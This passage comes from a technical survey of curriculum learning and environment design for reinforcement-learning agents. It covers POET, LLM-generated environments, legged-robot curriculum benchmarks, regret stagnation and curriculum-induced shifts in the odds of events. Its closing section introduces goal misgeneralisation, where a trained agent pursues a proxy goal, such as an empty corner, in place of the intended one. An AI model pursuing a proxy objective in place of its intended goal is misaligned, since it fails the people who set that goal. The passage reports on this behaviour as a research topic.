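Transfers were common in all three runs. POET made about 19,000 replacement attempts per run, testing all the other agents on one course each time, and about half of these attempts led to a replacement. To measure how much transfer helped, Wang and colleagues ran POET three more times without it. The agents in these runs solved no extremely challenging courses, and the courses they did solve covered less of the range of possible obstacles.

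This is stronger than the earlier evidence because it compares whole runs. However, extra computation may explain part of the difference. With 20 courses, each replacement attempt gives each of the 19 visiting agents one training step. This adds roughly 360,000 steps per run to the 500,000 or so from ordinary training of 20 agents for 25,200 iterations. If the runs without transfer had the same number of iterations, they had far fewer training steps.

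*Transfer Dynamics in Emergent Evolutionary Curricula* (Dharna, Hoover and colleagues, 2022) examined transfer in a maze game in which the agent must fetch a key, avoid monsters and reach a door. After each run, the researchers sorted the evolved levels into types, using features such as the number of monsters and the distance to the key. Most transfers took place within a type, but 39 to 75 per cent of the solved levels, depending on the run, had involved a transfer from another type. The researchers conclude that transfers between types are crucial, but the percentages alone do not show that those levels would otherwise have stayed unsolved.

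They also tested the minimal criterion. Rewards in the game are too sparse for bounds like 50 and 300, so a level counted as too easy if a random player could win it and too hard if a planning program could not. When they removed this test, most new levels were of one type, fewer transfers crossed between types, and the share of solved levels fell. There were only two such runs, one with single doors and one with several, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The result suggests that the criterion helped keep the levels varied as well as saving time on hopeless ones.

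### Objections to POET

Dennis and colleagues, who developed PAIRED, object that POET wastes computation by generating many environments, testing all its agents in them and discarding environments according to a hand-chosen reward threshold. POET does use a lot of computation. It produces 512 candidates each time it creates new courses, and its transfer attempts take up a large share of all training steps. PAIRED needs no such threshold, but its training proved unstable.

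The thresholds also depend on the domain. The researchers could interpret a score of 230 for this walker because they had watched what agents with such scores could do. Dharna and colleagues had to devise a new criterion for their game, which requires a program that can simulate moves ahead. Wang and colleagues do not report how the results change with other thresholds, so it is unclear how carefully a designer would have to set them.

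A third objection is that POET produces specialised agents. According to *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, the ACCEL paper, these specialists may master courses that a single general agent cannot, but they may also overfit to their own courses and should not be expected to handle the full range. Jiang thinks whether specialists or a generalist is better depends on the application. POET's developers later tested the agents from the first 80 courses of a run on all 80 and confirmed that they were specialised. Agents mostly failed on courses created much later than their own, and had limited success even on earlier ones.

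Stensby, Ellefsen and Glette (2021), in *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-ended Environment*, compared POET with a simple handmade curriculum. They evolved the walker's leg sizes along with its controller and kept POET's score bounds of 200 and 50 to 300. The handmade curriculum rotated quickly between flat ground and four courses with one type of obstacle each, and made a course harder whenever a walker scored 150 on it. POET preserved more varied bodies and did better on courses similar to its training courses, but the handmade curriculum did best on the hardest unseen courses. However, each run took only about 1,900 processor hours, compared with roughly 61,000 for the original POET, and the researchers say POET had not yet reached very difficult courses.

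### Enhanced POET

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced POET*, respond to some of these problems. The original measure of novelty compared obstacle settings, which a designer had to choose for each domain. The new one compares how courses rank the agents:

1. Every current and archived agent attempts the course.
2. POET clips very low and very high scores to fixed limits, because differences among complete failures or among experts say little about what there is to learn.
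3. It converts the scores to ranks between −0.5 and 0.5. The distance between two courses is the ordinary straight-line distance between their lists of ranks.

Suppose three agents finish in the order A, B, C on one course and C, B, A on another. Their ranks are (0.5, 0, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0, 0.5), so the distance is √2, or about 1.41. A third course with the order A, B, C has a distance of 0 from the first, however different its terrain looks. A walker that keeps one leg raised may be the slowest on flat ground but the best on high stumps, so the stumps count as a new kind of challenge. On the original obstacle courses, this measure produced courses of the same diversity and difficulty as the hand-designed measure did, but it required about 82 per cent more computation.

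Transfer also became stricter. A visiting agent now has to beat the best of the resident's last five scores both before and after a training step, and POET skips the training step if the agent fails the first test. The share of transfer attempts that led to a replacement fell from 50 to 22 per cent, while POET solved equally difficult courses with about 20 per cent less computation. Many of the original replacements were therefore probably due to luck.

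The researchers also replaced the fixed set of obstacles with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the ground height. Mutations can change the network's weights and add nodes and connections. The terrain starts out flat or sloping and can become irregular in ways that a list of stump heights and gap widths cannot describe.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the comparison with other training methods on 15 courses from early, middle and late stages of five runs. They used both the evolution strategy and PPO, and trained agents either directly on the target course or on terrain that changed gradually from flat ground to the target in 50 steps. These methods solved many early courses but fell significantly short of POET on late ones, so the failure is not due to one optimiser alone. However, the targets were again courses that POET had already solved. Enhanced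 POET also kept fixed score thresholds for reproduction, admission and success, so only its measure of novelty became independent of the domain.

### When new courses run out

Because POET has no final goal, Wang and colleagues track its progress by counting the novel environments it has created and solved so far, a measure they call ANNECS. A course counts only if POET eventually solves it and it passes the minimal criterion against every agent from the entire run, which excludes courses that an old agent can already complete easily.

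The count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations with the original POET, but with Enhanced POET it kept rising until the runs ended at 60,000, though somewhat more slowly after 30,000. Both results are medians of five runs. Wang and colleagues attribute the original plateau to the limited obstacle settings, which eventually leave nothing new to try. That explanation is plausible, but Enhanced POET changed the terrain, the novelty measure and the transfer rule together, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

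The researchers think Enhanced POET, by contrast, slows down because agents need more training on harder courses to reach the score at which a course may reproduce. They also expect the count to stop rising eventually, because a walker with a fixed body can cross only a limited range of terrain. Their claim that the algorithm itself has no limit remains a conjecture, since every run so far has used a world with limits. An Enhanced POET run of 60,000 iterations already takes about 12 days on 750 processor cores.

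### Descendants that write environments as code

Recent successors use language models to widen the range of environments. *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents* (2025) describes LLM-POET, in which a language model, rather than hand-coded mutations, generates new terrains for soft robots. In OMNI-EPIC, a language model writes the environments and their rewards as code. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (2025) explains that an archive of earlier environments helps the model judge whether a new one is interesting, meaning novel and suitably difficult. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) lists several newer systems, including SimWorld Studio, which builds 3D scenes and checks them with physics and vision tests.

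In *COvolve*, Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026) use the language model GPT-5.2 to write both the environments and the policies as Python programs. They tested the method on grid mazes, two-dimensional navigation and simulated city driving. The model proposes several variations of the latest environment, and the system keeps the one on which the current policies do worst. The model then writes a new policy for that environment. Selecting the worst case instead of applying a minimal criterion can favor impossible levels, so the mazes need handwritten checks to rule them out.

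COvolve also handles forgetting differently. It keeps all earlier policies and measures each one's success rate in every environment so far. From these rates it computes the mixture of policies with the best worst-case result, and it draws one policy from the mixture at the start of each episode. Sygkounas and colleagues report that this mixture prevented the forgetting they saw when they kept only the latest policy. However, the mixture does not combine its members' skills. If one policy always solves the first of two mazes and never the second, and another does the reverse, the best mixture uses each policy half the time and solves either maze in only 50 per cent of episodes. POET's transfers can do more in such a case, because an agent that moves to a new course keeps training there and may add a new skill to its old one.

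## What agents trained on these curricula learn

When researchers report that a curriculum works, they may mean that the student learned faster, that it solves harder levels of the same kind, that it handles new kinds of level, or that it gained a general ability. Papers often make several of these claims at once, but each needs a separate test.

Faster learning means better results on a fixed set of test levels after the same amount of experience. That experience should include the steps the teacher uses to score levels and the steps any second agent takes. Runs should continue until the learning curves flatten, because a slower method may still catch up.

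Researchers can test whether a student handles hard levels of the kind it trained on by drawing unseen levels from the training generator and reporting a measure of the worst results, such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), alongside the average. They should leave out levels that no policy can solve, since these lower every method's score equally.

Testing whether agents transfer to new kinds of level requires levels that the generator rarely or never produces. How new a test level is will always be a matter of degree. PAIRED's success in hand-designed mazes is evidence of such transfer, although those mazes had the same tiles and goal as the training mazes.

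A general ability is the hardest kind of learning to demonstrate. One good sign is that a student does better on its fifth attempt at an unfamiliar task than on its first while its network weights stay fixed. If erasing its memory between attempts removes the improvement, the student must have been learning during play. A new gait, like the one POET's kneeling walker acquired, is a skill but not a general ability in this sense. A student with high scores may also have learned the wrong goal.

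### The Rubik's cube hand

OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) describes an early case in which a curriculum seems to have taught a policy to adapt during play. The researchers trained the policy entirely in simulation and then ran it on a real five-fingered hand. A conventional solver chose which face of the cube to turn, so the policy had to learn only how to handle the cube.

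The curriculum, automatic domain randomisation, started with a single simulated environment and expanded to a range of them. Each physical property, such as the size of the cube or the friction of the fingers, had a lower and an upper bound. From time to time, the teacher set one property to one of its bounds and recorded how well the hand performed. If average performance exceeded an upper threshold, the teacher moved that bound outwards, and if it fell below a lower threshold, the teacher moved it inwards. Like Goal GAN, the method compares performance with two thresholds, but it applies them to the edges of a range instead of to individual tasks.

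In ten attempts per test, the best policy solved 60 per cent of scrambles that took 15 turns to undo and 20 per cent of the hardest scrambles, which took 26. A policy trained with hand-set ranges managed only a few moves. The best policies had also trained for much longer, so the curriculum may not account for the whole difference. On the simpler task of turning a block, policies learned faster when the ranges widened gradually than when training began with wide, fixed ranges. The easy start, the teacher's adjustments to performance, or both could explain the faster learning.

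The evidence that the policy adapts comes from simulations in which the researchers erased its memory, changed the physics or disabled a joint partway through an episode. Each time, the hand became slower at turning the cube and then recovered over the next few moves, although the policy's weights had not changed. The policy had therefore learned to adjust to the physics it encountered. This ability is narrow, because the task was always to manipulate the same kind of object.

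### The Adaptive Agent

DeepMind's *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agent Team, 2023) tested whether an agent in a simulated three-dimensional world could adapt to a task's rules as well as its physics. The world had more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. In many of them, bringing two objects together turned them into something else, and the agent had to discover which combinations helped. It played each task several times in a row and kept its memory between attempts. Its score on unfamiliar tasks rose from one attempt to the next, at a pace comparable to human players'.

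The team compared uniform sampling of tasks with two curricula. One filtered out tasks that looked too easy or too hard, partly by checking how well an agent that did nothing would score. The other was a version of PLR. Both curricula beat uniform sampling. Larger memory networks and larger pools of training tasks also improved adaptation, and the team described these and the curriculum as all necessary. The new tasks still took place in the same world where the agent had trained.

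Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. Work from 2025 and 2026 has continued in smaller environments that other groups have the resources to rerun, and has focused more on success in new levels than on improvement over repeated attempts.

### Fourteen curricula on five walking robots

The most direct test of whether adaptive selection matters is in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, an October 2026 preprint by Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas. They trained five simulated four-legged robots with fourteen curricula and five random seeds each, for a total of 350 runs. The robots are Unitree's Go1 and Go2, Google's Barkour, Boston Dynamics' Spot, and W01-TEK from Wrocław University of Science and Technology. All the curricula trained the same PPO student, for 300 million steps on W01-TEK and one billion on each of the other robots.

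A level is a patch of ground with eight settings for its slope, stairs, bumps, gaps and blocks. The robot receives a velocity command and succeeds if it ends far enough from its starting point without falling. The policy cannot see the terrain, but the critic receives a coarse height map and can therefore distinguish levels. Rutherford and colleagues suspected that the critic in JaxNav could not do this.

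The researchers set the difficulty d of a level by how much they flatten a random terrain. At d = 1 the terrain is unchanged, and at d = 0.25 an 18-degree slope becomes 4.5 degrees and a 5-centimetre step becomes 1.25 centimetres.

This scale makes two controls possible. One trains the robot only on levels with d = 0.1, and the other gives each level a random difficulty between 0 and 1. Neither control scores levels, stores them or reacts to the robot's performance. If an adaptive method beats plain randomisation only because it supplies more easy levels, the controls should do as well as that method.

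The benchmark also includes a terrain curriculum that is standard in legged robotics. Each of 256 groups of 32 simulated robots stays on one terrain for the whole run, while the terrain's difficulty changes in steps of 0.1. The terrain gets harder when at least half the group succeeds, and easier when the robots cover on average less than half the distance their commands imply. The rule doesn't calculate a score, but it should keep many groups near the difficulty at which half the robots succeed, where p(1−p) is highest.

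The table shows average success rates in per cent for two of the robots. The held-out terrain consists of regular stairs, slopes, trenches, waves and blocks that no method trained on.

| Curriculum | Go1, d = 0.25 | Go1, d = 1 | Go1, held-out | Barkour, d = 0.25 | Barkour, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain randomisation (d = 1) | 34.9 | 3.9 | 30.2 | 20.9 | 22.3 |
| Easy levels only (d = 0.1) | 61.6 | 13.2 | 38.6 | 59.5 | 28.3 |
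| Mixed difficulty | 61.2 | 15.8 | 42.5 | 36.4 | 34.2 |
| Terrain curriculum | 62.3 | 19.1 | 45.8 | 60.1 | 42.8 |
| Robust PLR | 45.9 | 8.3 | 38.3 | 33.5 | 37.0 |
| PLR scored by p(1−p) | 45.1 | 10.3 | 40.5 | 31.1 | 45.2 |
| ACCEL | 53.7 | 16.0 | 45.1 | 54.7 | 38.3 |
| ACCEL scored by learning progress | 64.0 | 17.5 | 40.4 | 59.0 | 30.1 |
| PAIRED | 28.9 | 4.1 | 37.3 | 23.0 | 27.1 |

On Go1 at d = 0.25, training on easy levels alone raised success by almost 27 percentage points, and the terrain curriculum added at most another 0.7 points. Robust PLR and ACCEL, which select levels, did worse than easy levels alone. Even a Go1 that follows every command perfectly gets far enough in only about 70 per cent of attempts, because some commands make it turn too much. The leading methods were close to this maximum, so the test can hardly separate them.

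The similarity between levels at d = 0.1 and d = 0.25 does not seem to fully explain the easy control's advantage, because the control also did better at full difficulty. Robots that had never trained above d = 0.1 solved 13.2 per cent of the full-difficulty levels, compared with 3.9 per cent for robots trained with plain randomisation, which had practised on such levels. In the benchmark's reference units, the steps in the easy levels are at most half a centimetre high, yet robots trained there could climb 3.5-centimetre steps half the time. For robots trained on steps of up to 5 centimetres, the equivalent height was 3.0 centimetres. This is probably because a robot learns to walk well only where it can stay on its feet, and a good gait then also works on rougher ground.

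The choice of levels made a large difference even though these robots receive a reward at every step for following the command. This limits the scope of an earlier theoretical result by Vastola and colleagues, who predicted marginal gains from curricula under dense rewards.

On Go1, Go2 and Barkour, the method that scored highest on random levels did not score highest on held-out terrain. The easy control and the terrain curriculum tied on Go1's random levels but differed by 7 points on its held-out terrain, and by 14.5 points on Barkour's. PLR with the learnability score did poorly on Barkour's random levels but had the best score on its held-out terrain. Easy levels seem to teach steady walking but not enough about large obstacles.

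The held-out test measures a modest kind of transfer, because stairs, slopes and blocks also occur in training, though in less regular form. Some test terrain is harder than anything in training. For example, the test includes trenches up to 20 centimetres wide, while gaps in training are at most 6 centimetres wide.

### What the scores contributed

Several of the curricula differ only in how they score levels, which makes the comparison cleaner than in most earlier papers. Replacing positive value loss with p(1−p) in PLR's buffer made little difference on Go1 but raised Barkour's held-out success from 37.0 to 45.2 per cent. The same kind of change did not consistently help ACCEL. On W01-TEK at d = 0.25, a version using p(1−p) scored 83.8 per cent, compared with 91.2 per cent for the matching version using positive value loss.

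The random commands may have made the learnability score less effective. With the test commands, even a perfect Go1 on flat ground fails about 30 per cent of the time, so p(1−p) is 0.21, close to its maximum of 0.25, although the robot has nothing left to learn there. This is a milder version of the problem in the coin-flip maze. In training, some commands are too slow for the robot to cover the required distance.

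ACCEL with learning progress scored highest on Go1's random levels, but on every robot except Go2 it scored within 2.5 points of the easy control on both random and held-out terrain. This suggests that its selection of levels added little beyond the easy levels it started from. One possible cause is that a newly edited level has a learning-progress score of 0 until the student has played it twice, so harder variations are slow to gain priority. The score is also negative for levels on which the student has got worse, like the slipping maze, so they rank last.

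PAIRED came last or nearly last on most robots. One of Mediratta and colleagues' remedies, making the antagonist and the protagonist copy each other, produced the best results on Spot in every test but failed almost completely on Go2, where it succeeded in 0.2 per cent of attempts at d = 0.25. On Spot, the choice of curriculum mattered little for random levels at that difficulty, with all fourteen methods succeeding in between 14.1 and 17.9 per cent of attempts. It mattered more on held-out terrain, where two-way copying had a success rate of 23.2 per cent, compared with 9.9 per cent for plain randomisation.

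### Costs, failed runs and statistics

Outside the PAIRED family, every method took about the same time on a given robot, between half an hour and an hour on one graphics processor. The methods that replay levels use a fifth to a quarter of their steps for scoring, so ACCEL's student on Go1 learned from 786 million of its billion steps. PAIRED trailed even though it had more computation. Its antagonist doubles the number of simulated steps, and Gilewicz and colleagues did not count the extra steps against its budget.

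The learning curves for W01-TEK flattened after about 100 million steps. Those for Go1 and Barkour were still rising when training stopped at a billion steps, so a longer run could change how the methods rank on those two robots.

In some runs, the Go2 robot never learned to walk. Most methods outside the PAIRED family reached 61 to 64 per cent on flat ground. Plain randomisation averaged 51 per cent with a standard deviation of about 22 points, which is consistent with four normal runs and one failure. Three of the adaptive methods had similar averages and spreads. With five runs per method, a single failure can move a method several places in the ranking.

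Failures also distort the significance tests. Gilewicz and colleagues put a method in the "top group" if it is not significantly worse than the best one, and a method whose results vary widely passes that test easily. On W01-TEK, PAIRED with two-way copying averaged 70.3 per cent, with a standard deviation of 26.4, and is in the top group at d = 0.25, while the easy control is not, even though it averaged 90.2 per cent with very little variation. The terrain curriculum was in 13 of the 20 top groups, ACCEL in 11 and plain randomisation in none, but inconsistent results also raise a method's count.

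The 20 groups are also based on 260 comparisons, with no correction for making so many. If all the methods were equally good, about 13 comparisons would look significant by chance, and probably more, because each comparison is with whichever method happened to rank first. The large differences on Go1 and Barkour are well beyond what chance would produce, but many of the smaller ones are not.

The study is also a preprint, and it tested only one learning algorithm and no physical robots. Its version of Sampling for Learnability only swaps the score in PLR's buffer and omits the large periodic search, so the benchmark does not really test the method as Rutherford and colleagues designed it.

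### When most random tasks are impossible

The robots' levels have an obvious easy end, flat ground, but other domains lack one, and random sampling may produce mostly impossible tasks. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) study this problem in MiniGrid, generating both the level and the instruction the student must follow in it. A task has one to five steps, such as going to a ball and then to a red square, and the student receives a reward only for completing all of them.

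If the teacher draws tasks and levels independently, it may pair the task of opening a red door with a level that has no doors. If each step of a task had a one in three chance of being possible in a random level, independently of the other steps, a five-step task would be possible in only about one level in 243.

The method, ATLAS, applies robust PLR and ACCEL to pairs of tasks and levels. ACCEL's edits can add a room, move an object, or change a step of the task. They can also build new tasks from a partial success. For example, if the student completes only the first two of four steps, the teacher can create a task from those two steps, or one that starts where the student stopped and consists of the remaining two.

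Across five runs per method, students trained on random pairs solved almost no problems. Robust PLR and ACCEL did far better and had similar averages, with ACCEL ahead on the hardest problems. On 150 hand-designed problems, the two performed about equally well by the end of training, though ACCEL learned faster at first. Robust PLR draws its new pairs from the same distribution as random sampling, so its advantage must come from selection and replay, not from starting with easy pairs.

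Another version of ACCEL began with single rooms, one object and one-step tasks, and produced everything harder through edits. It performed about as well as the others, so starting simple and making edits can work here, as can selecting from a varied pool. The main comparison has no control trained only on simple pairs, so it does not show how well the student would have performed after training on easy tasks alone.

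*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes a similar problem in two-player games. The opponent and the level that are each hardest on average do not necessarily form the most useful pair. For example, an opponent that wins by hiding behind walls poses little threat on an open field. A teacher that chose opponents and levels separately would miss these interactions. Samvelyan's method, MAESTRO, chooses them together and keeps a separate buffer of high-regret levels for each opponent.

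Güzel and colleagues also used a curriculum that did not start with easy situations. Their simulator was a neural network trained on recordings of games. PLR raised the return on unseen levels in all seven games, by between 16 and 41 per cent, compared with choosing starting images and episode lengths at random. In CoinRun, PLR began to select longer simulated episodes than random sampling did after about 4 million of the 5 million training steps. The researchers interpret this as a shift towards harder situations, although longer episodes are not always harder.

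This test supports the claim about new levels of the same kind, since the students played the games from which the recordings came. The evidence is also more limited than for the robots, with three runs per method, each taking about four days on one graphics card. The score favours outcomes that are better than expected, so it may also favour a learned simulator's mistakes, such as a reward that the real game would not give. This risk does not arise with an ordinary game engine.

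### Easy levels or adaptive selection?

The two controls in the robot benchmark allow a rough estimate of how much each contributes. The table gives the percentage success rates of all five robots on held-out terrain.

| Robot | Plain randomisation | Easy levels only | Mixed difficulty | Terrain curriculum | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W01-TEK | 52.5 | 55.4 | 58.5 | 58.9 | 57.5 |
| Go1 | 30.2 | 38.6 | 42.5 | 45.8 | 45.1 |
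| Go2 | 20.4 | 23.8 | 27.4 | 27.7 | 33.4 |
| Barkour | 22.3 | 28.3 | 34.2 | 42.8 | 38.3 |
| Spot | 9.9 | 8.0 | 11.8 | 11.9 | 17.1 |

Mixing easy and hard levels at random beat plain randomisation by an average of 7.8 points. The terrain curriculum beat this mix by another 2.5 points on average, and ACCEL beat it by 3.4. By this measure, about 70 to 75 per cent of the improvement came from a better spread of difficulties, which requires no teacher. Gilewicz and colleagues advise against pooling the robots because the same levels are harder for some than for others, and the averages hide large differences between robots. The terrain curriculum beat mixed difficulty by 8.6 points on Barkour but by less than half a point on three of the robots. On random levels at d = 0.25, it never beat easy levels alone by more than 2.4 points.

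These figures may overstate or understate the benefit of adaptive selection. None of the fourteen curricula raises the difficulty on a fixed schedule, so the benchmark cannot show whether the terrain curriculum gains from responding to the robots or only from moving from easy levels to hard ones. The terrain curriculum also keeps the same 256 terrains throughout, while mixed difficulty always uses new ones. The figures may understate the benefit because robust PLR, which had no easy generator, still beat plain randomisation by 11 points on Go1 and 12.6 on Barkour at d = 0.25. That is about 40 per cent of the gain from easy levels on Go1 and a third on Barkour. On the other three robots, this kind of selection brought no significant gain.

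Earlier experiments with ACCEL fit this estimate, since starting with simple levels mattered more for the two-legged walker than editing levels did. A fair baseline for a new curriculum is therefore random levels with a sensible mix of difficulties, but many earlier papers compared their methods only with random levels at full difficulty.

Designers can use such a baseline only if they know in advance how to make a level easier. They can flatten terrain, but a random seed has no difficulty setting, and a task paired with a random level may be impossible for reasons that are hard to detect. Adaptive selection has its clearest advantage in these cases because the student's results are the main evidence of which tasks it can learn from.

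## Stagnation and drift: when difficult tasks stop being useful

PAIRED's adversary collapsed because it was hard to train, and the replay methods often missed useful levels because they estimated regret badly. But even a teacher that scores every level exactly and maximises its signal can give the student poor practice. The student may keep practising levels on which it cannot improve, misjudge how likely events are, pursue the wrong goal, or repeat tasks from which it can learn nothing more.

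### High regret that no policy can remove

Among the six test mazes, the coin-flip maze had a true regret of 0 because no policy could find the exit more than half the time. That value depends on what counts as a level. If the teacher fixes the correct door when it builds the maze, there are two levels that look identical to the student. The best attainable success rate on each is 1, because one policy always opens the left door and another always opens the right. A student that guesses has a regret of 0.5 on both levels. If it opens one door more often, its regret falls on one level and rises on the other, so the larger regret never drops below 0.5.

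*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting problem regret stagnation. In its example, the teacher can choose ordinary mazes or two T-shaped mazes, each with the goal at the end of one arm. The student cannot see which arm is correct. It receives 1 for the correct arm and −1 for the wrong one, so guessing gives an average reward of 0 and a regret of 1. The reward in an ordinary maze is at most 0.9, so even a student that fails every ordinary maze has a regret of no more than 0.9. A perfect regret-maximising teacher would therefore show each T-maze half the time and never show an ordinary maze. The student would reach the lowest possible worst-case regret without learning to solve ordinary mazes, although another policy with the same worst-case regret could solve them all.

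Beukman and colleagues keep the minimax regret objective but apply it repeatedly:

1. The student and the teacher train until the student reaches the lowest worst-case regret over all levels.
2. The student's behaviour is now fixed in every situation that can arise in the levels the teacher used, where a situation means everything the student has observed and done so far in the episode.
3. The teacher drops those levels and looks for the highest regret among the rest. The student may change its behaviour only in other situations.
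4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the teacher has used every level.

Each round provably keeps the original bound on worst-case regret and never increases the worst-case regret on the remaining levels. In the example, the first round fixes the student's behavior in the T-mazes, and the second can reduce the regret on ordinary mazes from 0.9 to 0. The restriction in step 3 has a drawback when levels overlap. If an ordinary maze begins with the same view as a T-maze, the student must act as it did in the T-maze until the views differ.

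Their algorithm, ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions), approximates this by replacing the full sequence of rounds with a few level buffers, such as four. It runs robust PLR on the first buffer for a fixed number of steps, then starts a new buffer that rejects any level the student cannot tell apart from earlier ones. It trains a single policy throughout, which learns only from the parts of an episode that could not have occurred in the earlier buffers.

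The clearest test was a game with 64 levers, one of which was correct. Pulling the correct lever earned 1 and pulling any other earned −1, but the teacher could hide which lever was correct, and this multiplied the rewards by ten. When the correct lever was hidden, guessing earned about −9.7 on average and the best possible return was 10, so the regret was 19.7. When it was visible, regret could not exceed 2. Robust PLR therefore trained almost entirely on games where the correct lever was hidden. In those games, both robust PLR and ReMiDi found the correct lever about once in 64 attempts, which is the best any policy can do. When the correct lever was visible, ReMiDi's student always pulled it, while robust PLR's student acted more or less at random.

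The same thing happened with simulated robots that had to walk forward. The teacher could disturb their movements or replace walking with guessing an arbitrary action. On undisturbed walking, the four robots averaged returns of −50, −19, 67 and 126 after training with robust PLR, and 257, 321, 193 and 344 after training with ReMiDi, over ten runs each. In a third experiment, the teacher could blindfold the student in mazes. Robust PLR chose blindfolded levels almost exclusively, but its student solved many ordinary test mazes, though fewer than ReMiDi's, so practice on levels with irreducible regret can still be useful.

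Beukman and colleagues designed these tasks to have high irreducible regret and used exact regret as the score. They note that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because one policy could do well on all the levels and partly because the regret estimates were inaccurate. More accurate estimates would make stagnation worse. ReMiDi also requires checking whether a given sequence of observations could have occurred in an earlier set of levels. The researchers could compute this exactly in their environments, but in a complex simulator they would probably have to learn it.

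Choosing tasks by learning progress could fix stagnation. Measured exactly, learning progress is 0 for a student that has settled on guessing, so the teacher would move on to other tasks. Learnability helps with the hidden levers, which score only about 0.015 because the student succeeds once in 64 attempts. It doesn't help with the T-mazes, which get the maximum score of 0.25 because the student succeeds half the time.

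### When the curriculum changes the odds

Hidden events can also reduce what the student earns in real use when it could do better than guess. Suppose a prize worth 1 lies behind door A in 80 per cent of real cases and behind door B in the rest, and the student cannot see which. It should always open A, which earns 0.8 on average. But a student that always opens A has a regret of 0 when the prize is behind A and 1 when it is behind B, so a regret-maximising teacher puts the prize behind B. If the student switches to B, the teacher moves the prize to A. The two settle when the teacher uses each door equally often. Every policy then earns 0.5 on average in training, so the student has no reason to prefer A. The policy with the lowest worst-case regret opens each door half the time, and it would earn 0.5 in real use instead of 0.8.

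Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this mismatch between the settings in the curriculum and those in real use curriculum-induced covariate shift. It does harm when the best policy under the curriculum's odds differs from the best policy under the real ones. To see when that happens, let τ be everything the student has observed and done so far, and θ the settings of the level. The value of a policy π at that point is

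V(π|τ) ∝ Σ_θ P(θ) P(τ|θ) V(π|τ, θ)

where P(θ) is the frequency of each setting. The curriculum changes only P(θ). If τ already reveals θ, a single term of the sum remains and its frequency no longer matters. A teacher can therefore show unusual wall layouts as often as it likes to a student that sees the walls. The shift matters for what Jiang and colleagues call aleatoric parameters, which the student cannot work out from its experience so far, such as the location of the prize.

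The simplest remedy is to let the teacher choose everything except the hidden parameters, which are drawn at their real frequencies. Jiang and colleagues call this naive grounding. It works for the two doors, where the hidden parameter affects only the final reward, but it prevents the teacher from giving extra practice with rare events. For example, a student learning to drive needs to practise on ice but should not learn to expect ice on every road.

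SAMPLR (Sample-Matched PLR) lets the teacher choose hidden parameters and corrects the student's updates instead. At each step of a replayed level:

1. The student chooses an action on the basis of what it has observed.
2. A belief model calculates how likely each hidden state is, given those observations and the real frequencies, and draws one.
3. A simulator carries out the student's action from the state drawn.
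4. The student learns from the reward and the next state in this simulated step, which the researchers call a fictitious transition.

In the two-door example, the teacher may put the prize behind B every time. The update still draws the prize's location from the real odds, so opening A earns 0.8 on average and opening B earns 0.2. In the ice experiments, the draw also depends on what has happened so far. Each track's ice rate comes from a distribution with a mean of 6 per cent, but if 4 of the first 10 tiles have been icy, the expected rate for the rest of the track rises to 19 per cent. The student therefore learns to be careful only after it has met ice.

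The correction needs a simulator that can jump to a specified state, and it needs the real frequencies or a good estimate of them. It also assumes that the curriculum gives every possible setting some probability. Beukman and colleagues point out that regret stagnation breaks this assumption, because the teacher may never show the ordinary mazes. In that case, the correction cannot teach the student about them.

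Jiang and colleagues first ran tests in a game where the student passes through up to eight rooms, kicking open locked doors, and then eats an apple or a banana. The apple was correct 70 per cent of the time, for a reward of 3, and the banana 30 per cent of the time, for a reward of 10. Always eating the banana was therefore best, averaging 3.0 against 2.1 for the apple. Domain randomisation levelled off at a return of about 1.0 because the student struggled to get through the rooms. Robust PLR did worst because its curriculum kept switching which fruit was the better choice. Naive grounding, which is equivalent to SAMPLR in this game, kept the true odds for each fruit while still increasing the number of rooms, and its student solved more complex layouts.

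The second test was a racing game with invisible ice, where the car cannot brake or accelerate. The table shows the average return on unseen Formula One tracks over ten training runs.

| Ice on the test tracks | Domain randomisation | Robust PLR | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real frequencies | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% of tiles | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% of tiles | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
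| 60% of tiles | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% of tiles | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR matched naive grounding at the real frequencies and did better on very icy tracks, where naive grounding had given the student too little practice. Robust PLR came last in every row. It showed the student less ice than domain randomisation did, so too much ice was not the reason. Jiang and colleagues explain that dry tracks allow higher returns, and regret grows with the size of the returns, so the teacher chose dry tracks more often. It can therefore be hard to predict which way a curriculum will shift the odds. The conditions also favoured SAMPLR, since its belief model was a second copy of the simulator that used the exact ice distribution.

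Measuring difficulty more accurately would not prevent such a shift, because even exact regret produces the equal odds in the two-door example. Exact learnability does not shift the odds in that example, because a student that opens A with probability x has a learnability of x(1−x) wherever the prize is. With three doors, however, learnability can depend on where the prize is. A student that opens the doors 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time has a learnability of 0.24, 0.21 and 0.09 on the levels with the prize behind the first, second and third door. Any teacher that scores a level after fixing its hidden events can shift the frequency of those events, so the remedy has to act on the frequencies or on the updates.

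### Learning the wrong goal

A student may also learn the wrong goal if pursuing it earns rewards in training. Suppose a student controls a mouse in a maze and earns a reward for reaching the cheese, which is nearly always in the top left corner. Going to the corner is a proxy goal because it requires the same behaviour as the true goal in most training levels, but not elsewhere. If the student still navigates well in new mazes but goes to the empty corner, researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

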